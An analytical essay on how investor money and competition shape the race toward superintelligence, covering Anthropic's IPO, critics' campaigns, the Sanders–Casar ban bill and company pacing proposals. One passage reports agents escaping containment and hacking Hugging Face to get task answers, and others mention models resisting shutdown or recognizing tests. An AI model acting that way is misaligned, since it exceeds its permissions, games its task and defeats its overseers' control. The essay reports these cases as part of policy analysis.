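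A second campaign targeted Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000.

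The first signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Torres. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and presumably doesn't object to racing itself. Some signatories have business interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and Joseph Jacks founded OSS Capital, a venture firm that backs open-source startups.

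The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

Anthropic's securities filing supports the first charge. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps build the next, and presents this as a possible competitive advantage. Claude already accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic boasts about self-improvement to investors "in private", but anyone could read about it in the filing. Anthropic was using self-improvement to sell its shares, but this does not show that investors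 had pushed for it.

The charge about safety pledges also has a factual basis, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. The Center alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York, while Clark says the company supported California's law. Both could be true if Anthropic bargained for a milder bill and then endorsed it.

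In the statement, the signatories count investors among the people Anthropic wants to win over, but don't accuse them of forcing the company to race. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who says the signatories are united in seeing danger in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A company could reach that conclusion without encouragement from its shareholders.

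### The argument in premises

The critics' remarks fit together into one argument about money:

1. The company that builds superintelligence first will win most of the profit.
2. Investors therefore pay companies to move fast.
3. Safety work takes time.
4. The people who profit would bear only a small part of the harm if something went wrong.
5. So companies and their investors will take more risk than the public would accept.

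Critics who say the first company wins most of the profit need evidence that an early lead lasts. So far leads have been short. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and was most venture firms' favorite in 2023, yet by November 2026 Anthropic was worth more. Superintelligence could be different, because a model that helps build its successor might widen its maker's lead with every generation. Anthropic's "virtuous cycle" is a claim of this kind, though a company selling shares has a strong incentive to make its lead look durable. The critics' argument can also work without a lasting lead, as long as investors and executives expect one and act accordingly.

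Rising share prices aren't enough to show that investors pay for speed, because Anthropic's investors may have been paying for good products, fast sales growth or even the company's reputation for caution. Better evidence would come from seeing whether a company that held back a finished model for safety reasons then saw its share price fall, investors refuse to join its next funding round, or its board replace the chief executive. Russell's remark suggests that executives expect such punishment, but it doesn't show that investors have ever carried it out.

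Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is good evidence that safety work takes time. Some safety work recovers its cost, as Sacks argues. Short-term gain conflicts most with safety work that customers may never notice, such as testing whether a model would try to avoid being shut down.

Critics also need to show that commercial pressure causes companies to cut this work. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a general retreat. Companies might have dropped pledges because of pressure from rivals or because they decided the pledges were badly designed. Internal records of these decisions would be more informative.

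The same problem affects the most alarming incident of the summer. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The breach is strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, but it doesn't show that investors were to blame, because a careful company without any could make the same mistake. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who resigned in September, does blame haste. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

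The premise about harm is the easiest to defend. Investors' financial losses are capped, while an AI-designed virus or a cyberattack on a power grid would hurt millions of people who own no shares. Human extinction would kill the investors too, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid it. But they would be weighing the danger to themselves and people they care about against a possible fortune, while everyone else would face the same danger with little or no chance of the fortune.

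Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because AI may also bring benefits that its makers can't charge for. If a company's model helped scientists cure a disease, patients and their families would gain far more than the company earned. Such benefits are externalities too, and they could give companies less reason to build AI than the public would want. To show that companies take too much risk, critics have to show that the uncompensated harm is likely to exceed the uncompensated benefit. Hinton's estimate would settle this for most people if it were right, but it is a personal judgment and other experts disagree with it. Critics would also need evidence about how much risk the public would accept in return for AI's benefits.

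### The Sanders–Casar bill and other demands

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to make superintelligence illegal. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published its main terms in a one-page summary. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy either of two kinds of system:

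- AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so
- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government

The wording on human performance covers much more than superintelligence in the usual sense, because a system would only have to match people at many tasks. Some models already on sale might qualify, depending on how a court read "a broad range". Those models could then be destroyed, since a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

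The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until the agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The summary doesn't define advanced AI or give a deadline for setting up the agency, so the pause could last for years. The agency would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands.

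A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also have to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies, and export controls.

A law of this kind would solve part of the problem Russell's executives described. It would bind every American company, so none would lose customers to a more reckless American rival, and investors would gain nothing by replacing a cautious chief executive. It would not bind Chinese companies, which is why the international agreements matter so much.

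Reports differ on the bill's status. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, called it "forthcoming", and Axios noted that the sponsors had not released the full text. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Sanders introduced it the same day. Casar was still campaigning for it on 30 November, and Sanders wants the Democratic majority elected that month to take it up. President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Hinton has said Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams.

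Sanders's second proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would affect investors sooner. It would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Frontier companies spend most of the money they raise on computing, so the moratorium would limit what new investment could buy. It would also delay data centers for businesses that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

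Other critics want a halt before either bill could take effect. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who signed the statement on Anthropic, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China.

Amodei's own plan for legislation doesn't satisfy these critics. He proposes independent tests, government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, they wrote that companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They fear that testing would hardly restrain companies, and they warn of regulatory capture. Sacks also warns of capture, but his concern is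 that testing would restrain companies too much.

### Replies to the critics

Many of the founders wanted to build very powerful AI before anyone offered them billions of dollars. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and that they say they wanted to put safety first. Hinton's account of curious researchers also suggests the work would have some appeal without large profits.

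This is a good reply to the claim that greed explains the whole race, but a weaker one to the claim that money makes the race faster. A founder may want to build superintelligence for idealistic reasons and still need investors to pay for the computers. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit.

Hinton's phrase "short-term profits" can also be challenged, because people interested only in quick profits would have invested elsewhere. Investors have paid for years of losses at OpenAI. Spark waited three and a half years for Anthropic's listing and still could not sell its shares.

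The critics would do better to drop the word "short-term". Short-termism means giving too little weight to later results, but an investor who waits ten years can still ignore harm to outsiders. The two problems also need different remedies. Rules that made investors hold their shares longer might reduce short-termism but would do little for people who never owned shares. Companies that spend more than they earn do still face some short-term pressure, because they have to impress investors again at every funding round.

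Many builders also sincerely expect AI to do enormous good. Amodei argues that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He believes companies can build it safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it" when they talk about danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by agreeing that AI could kill everyone. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance is more than 10% within the next decade.

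Anthropic's sincerity is a reason to doubt that its warnings are only marketing, but the critics' argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. An executive who fears superintelligence may still cut a test short if a less careful rival is about to release a similar model. Strong belief in AI's benefits could even make an executive more willing to risk other people's lives.

People who worry about AI disagree about what developers who share their concern should do. The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical, because Anthropic's example makes building AI seem acceptable for anybody. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, debated Shapira and thinks Anthropic is well placed to work on the safety problem. Even so, Miles said it would be better if no company were making progress toward superintelligence.

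## The case for using investors' money to build superintelligence safely

Some people who build AI accept much of what Hinton and Russell say about competition and still want to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's dangers worse. But he thinks authoritarian powers could end up with the technology if Anthropic stayed out. He wants careful developers at the front, where they can learn to make the most advanced models safe and press their rivals to do the same. Training those models costs billions of dollars, so careful developers need investors too.

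Similarly, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says the benefits of AI smarter than humans are so great that stopping its development forever would be neither possible nor desirable.

### Why Anthropic wants to succeed commercially

Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still make money, so that AI companies would start to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

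Training the most advanced models also gives a company's safety researchers something to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for safety research, and a company that trains them can study them without asking a rival for access.

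The best recent evidence for the race to the top is that Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do so too (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*). OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, since its agents had hacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

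Rivals can copy a weaker standard too, and other companies' retreat from their safety pledges may owe something to Anthropic's own.

### Safe Superintelligence and the safety-minded investors

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. When Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced the company in June 2024, they said its only product would be a safe superintelligence and its business model would leave safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

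Safe Superintelligence has no products, so it has no launch dates to meet or customers to lose. But it depends entirely on its investors, which include Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. If the money runs out before it builds superintelligence, it has to raise more or find something to sell. Its founders planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. In November 2025, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to release nothing before superintelligence might change, partly because he saw value in letting the public experience powerful AI.

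Some early investors in Anthropic also cared about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype and later the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021. He had earlier invested in DeepMind, partly to raise his concerns with the people building AI. An investor like Tallinn can also take a place that would otherwise go to someone who doesn't care about safety.

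Tallinn has had doubts. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another AI company also spread the technology. The same year he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

His money mattered more in 2021 than it would now. Anthropic raised more than 500 times as much in May 2026 alone, and it could easily have replaced one cautious investor. A cautious investor's shares can also end up with someone else. Sam Bankman-Fried, who professed concern about AI risk, put $500 million from his crypto business into Anthropic in 2022. After the business collapsed, the people running its bankruptcy had to sell the shares for the best price they could get, and the largest buyer was a company tied to Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala.

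### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Amodei admits there is a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, and that it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

The industry's history supports the objection that every well-funded newcomer adds pressure. Several groups of founders had reasons to distrust the existing companies, and each gave those companies another rival to keep up with. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, which owned DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a safer company, and Sutskever later did the same. Musk started xAI in 2023 because he distrusted both OpenAI and Google.

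Whether a careful company makes the world safer by joining the race depends on how its rivals react. Suppose that without it, whoever builds superintelligence first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk then falls to about 17% if rivals carry on as before. But if the extra competition makes rivals rush and raises their risk above 25%, the world would be safer without the careful company. If competition also makes the careful company less careful, raising its own risk to 15%, the benefit disappears once rivals' risk reaches 22.5%.

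Nobody can measure these chances, but rivals' behavior gives some clues. They have copied safety practices that take little time but have been less willing to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after their chief executives called for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. So Anthropic's example may improve how companies test their models without slowing the race, which is a good reason to ask for a law.

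### From voluntary pacing to a proposed law

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

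He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. He wanted to keep restrictions on chip exports in the meantime. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, but Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump still signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He described it as "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court (Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*). Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

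In November he set out five parts of a possible law, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarizes in detail.

**Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the dangers of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally, or selling it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not cover accidents during internal work, such as the Hugging Face breach.

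**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as helping someone make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. Testers would also check how well each company protects its models from theft. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but would have to follow a set procedure.

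**Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Amodei models this on banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks. The evaluators could come from the government or from licensed private organizations.

A **speed limit** would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, letting an agency extend the wait, and probably making exceptions for safety work. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the AI works. The rule wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be, and companies could keep using their older models during the wait.

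Under a pacing policy, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards needed at each one. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, even if the model posed no immediate danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and suggests giving the job to the AI safety body at NIST, the US standards agency.

Amodei's plan would let states pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still face lawsuits, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This leaves states more power than Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, under which federal law would have overridden state rules on the safety matters it covered. Amodei also wants to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centers,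 so that American companies keep a lead they could use to build more carefully.

Anthropic has started to follow some of these rules, but its waiting period is only 14 days. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase most of Anthropic's lead. The difference between the two periods gives a fair idea of how much less cautious the company thinks it has to be when acting alone. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to work such as security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

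Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay to its next model, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. One day's trading after a volatile first week is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders don't always demand speed.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits of their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI with perfectly good aims might be beyond human control if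 people couldn't understand it.

They say that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other companies were being as careful. Shared standards would reduce that disadvantage. A law could do the same, and Altman has said he would welcome one. But in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* he says companies shouldn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act.

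Altman and Brockman want to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = the average of −log(probability given to the correct next token)

A lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, a score of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A later model at about 0.76, or 47%, began solving long-standing problems in mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects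 further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

Small improvements in the score have brought large new abilities that nobody predicted, which is why a limit could be useful but would also be hard to set. Pachocki hasn't said where the first limit should be.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the figures but points out that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years apart, but they scored about the same because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, though OpenAI proposes using other tests too. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

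### Would the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He accepts that losing control of superintelligence is a legitimate worry, but thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Vice President JD Vance had raised a similar suspicion at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulations, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

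Critics on the left share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but objected to letting him set the pace when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Hot Air disputes Anthropic's claim that its rules would spare smaller developers, because a draft bill that the company circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 computing operations. Today's leading models use about 100 times as many, so the definition could cover much smaller developers. But the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That would exempt nearly all startups from the direct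 requirements, though Lawfare reports that startups doubt such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance.

The pacing rule fits the capture theory poorly. A capability threshold would stop the leading company first, which would give its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic could still gain if the rules discouraged new competitors or kept its customers from switching to a better model.

The draft bill did more damage to Anthropic's reputation among people who want strict rules. After it leaked in October, safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, said the draft put the June framework into legal language and left out things Anthropic would like in a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic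 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company shows what it is asking for when it circulates a bill. A draft law is better evidence of a company's aims than an essay. Amodei's November proposal is stricter in some respects, and the test will be whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same things.

### Is slowing down enough?

Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and repeated his call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that nobody has a reliable way to build a superintelligence with the right aims, or a good plan for what to do with it if they had one. He thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying under those conditions.

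Amodei still opposes a halt, and Altman says that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that progress will remain rapid.

Pachocki's own forecast supports the critics. He expects today's methods of checking a model's aims to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognizing tests. Both companies' proposals depend on such tests. If the tests stopped working, a strict regulator would have to refuse every model beyond the next threshold, and pacing would become the halt that Casar wants. A lenient regulator might accept weaker proof, especially if China seemed close behind.

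## The view that talk of superintelligence serves those who sell it

Amodei, Hinton and Casar all take superintelligence seriously enough to want rules for it. Other critics argue that companies' promises and warnings about superintelligence raise their valuations, attract capital and shape regulation, whether or not it ever arrives.

### What the talk is worth to a company

Even a small chance of superintelligence can justify a very high valuation. If investors think a company has a 1% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion, that chance adds $100 billion to its expected value. Persuading them that the chance is 2% adds another $100 billion, even if the company builds nothing new. The sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues in *Why Tech Hype Is Rising* (2025) that venture capital depends on exaggeration for a similar reason. Since a fund depends on a few big winners, founders have a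 reason to overstate the impact their technology will have. The higher valuation then attracts more investors.

Warnings about AI's dangers can also help companies sell shares. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow suspects that companies say their products might end the world so that investors will expect them to beat every rival, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*. PitchBook's analysts, quoted by Mint, call AI companies' appeals for safety "tactical market strategies". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested a slowdown days after it filed confidentially to go public. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing plan, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already asking the Senate for regulation in 2023, though the company was also raising money then.

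In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that executives who warn of extinction while building the technology present themselves as the only people responsible enough to control it. He considers it convenient that this role requires huge investment, light regulation and very few people in charge. He also thinks it is convenient to forecast human-level AI in five to 20 years, which is soon enough to justify spending now but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. He expects investors to keep the gains if the forecast comes true, and the public to bear much of the cost of the data centers if it fails.

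Meanwhile, O'Sullivan argues, people pay less attention to harm AI already does. His examples include software that sets the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses and low-paid workers who look at violent images to train content filters. He complains that regulators have followed the companies' lead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labor and civil rights but put its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models.

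That example fits the complaint about attention better than the one about light regulation. If executives talked about superintelligence to avoid rules, they got the opposite from Biden, whose order fell hardest on their own companies. They could lose even more if they succeed. The Hindustan Times column *AI wars* points out that if a company does build something close to superintelligence, Washington may insist on controlling it.

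### A way out of competition

Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that AI companies are afraid of each other. Customers can change chatbots at almost no cost, and he says many of OpenAI's best customers left for Claude after a major update. Gadget makers at a Las Vegas trade show told him they could switch suppliers with a click. A company therefore can't build one good model and profit from it for years. Doctorow compares such a company to a railroad whose rival opens a faster line next door as soon as its own is finished.

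The companies would all save money if they agreed to stop competing, but such an agreement would be illegal, and customers could still switch to cheap Chinese models. Doctorow thinks fear of superintelligence may solve both problems for the companies, because it gives the government a reason to let them cooperate and to protect them from Chinese competition.

Critics across the political spectrum agree with him about the pact. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says Amodei's plan would create a cartel and questions the independence of METR, whose researchers now work inside Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation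 whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Those ties are a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluators, but they aren't evidence about whether its models are dangerous.

WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that in September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. It also quotes David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, who estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. He says that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market.

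Bellamy's argument holds for a freeze that stops everyone at once, but Amodei's capability thresholds would stop the leader first. Like the companies he criticizes, Bellamy has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### How the idea of a race with China reached Washington

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says companies have used the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race in two ways. From the mid-2010s they mainly used it to resist new rules, including a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust bills in 2022. More recently they have also used it to ask for government help, arguing that if an AI company's success is a national interest, the government has a reason to invest in it, subsidize it and keep advanced chips from its Chinese rivals. OpenAI has argued that letting AI companies train on copyrighted work is a matter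 of national security. The institute warns that such companies could become too strategically important for the government to let them fail.

The argument doesn't suit every seller, since export controls cost Nvidia a large market.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many of the people who spread those fears had something to gain.

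| Who | Message | Possible or actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2017 | China had a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI | Billions in government funding, which he asked for |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 2018 | Limits on facial recognition would put the US behind China | Lighter rules after a privacy scandal |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times more on AI | A $249 million military deal in 2022 |
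| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either America or its adversaries would own AI | Government contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | The survival of the free world was at stake | A hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | California's AI safety bill would let China take the lead | Fewer rules for the firm's startups |

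Altman's claim seems to have had little evidence behind it. When intelligence officials asked for his source, he said "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which retells a New Yorker investigation. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. Andreessen says that when he mentions China, policymakers who favored regulation start saying that American companies need to win (Responsible Statecraft).

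In 2021 a national commission on AI endorsed the idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, led the commission, and its members were mostly industry insiders. The commission called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

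Some of the officials behind those restrictions had reached their own conclusions. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a small White House team that acted early because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. If computing power determines who leads, chips are the obvious thing to restrict. Buchanan, who became Biden's top AI adviser, discussed preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any mental task, on New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He had no connection to an AI lab at the time.

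Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted the US to stay several generations ahead of China in advanced technology (The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026)), but he was more cautious than the people selling AI. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, he described a future in which the winner takes "a heck of a lot" as one scenario, and said that heads of major AI labs believe we already live in it. He also wanted talks with China about safety. In January 2025 he told Axios that he worried about private companies controlling such a powerful technology (*Behind the Curtain* (2025)).

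Open Philanthropy funded two research centers that shaped the administration's thinking, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It had also given OpenAI $30 million. So some of the money behind the idea came from people who fear an AI catastrophe, whose motives differed from those of a company seeking contracts. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the publication's criticism of the foundation's network more credible.

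In a 25-minute call, Altman told President-elect Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, while preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the center of Trump's AI plans (The Japan Times (2025)). OpenAI later sent the administration policy proposals that mention China more than 30 times. But not all of Trump's advisers believed the forecast. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology.

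Sacks justified selling American chips to China by citing the same race that Biden's officials had cited to justify keeping them out.

### Useful, insincere or false?

People who distrust the companies often treat three claims as one: that talk of superintelligence is useful to sellers, that the sellers don't believe it, and that it is false. The first claim doesn't imply either of the others. A flood insurer gains when people worry about floods, but its managers may worry too, and the danger may be real.

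A seller's financial interest makes their claims less informative. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and that executives would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't. Their prediction should raise your estimate only to about 33%. It is very weak evidence, but it gives you no reason to lower your estimate.

Sincerity varies from person to person. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project looks insincere. But Sutskever complained in an email to other OpenAI leaders that the organization was losing sight of its mission to prevent an AGI "dictatorship", according to The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats*. The email was internal, so he wasn't writing to impress customers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of four AI companies sent a letter asking Washington to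 help plan a slowdown (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)).

A joint slowdown might suit these employees' companies, as Doctorow says, so their signing the letter is only moderate evidence that they are sincere. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's September pause are better evidence, because each company gave its rivals time to catch up.

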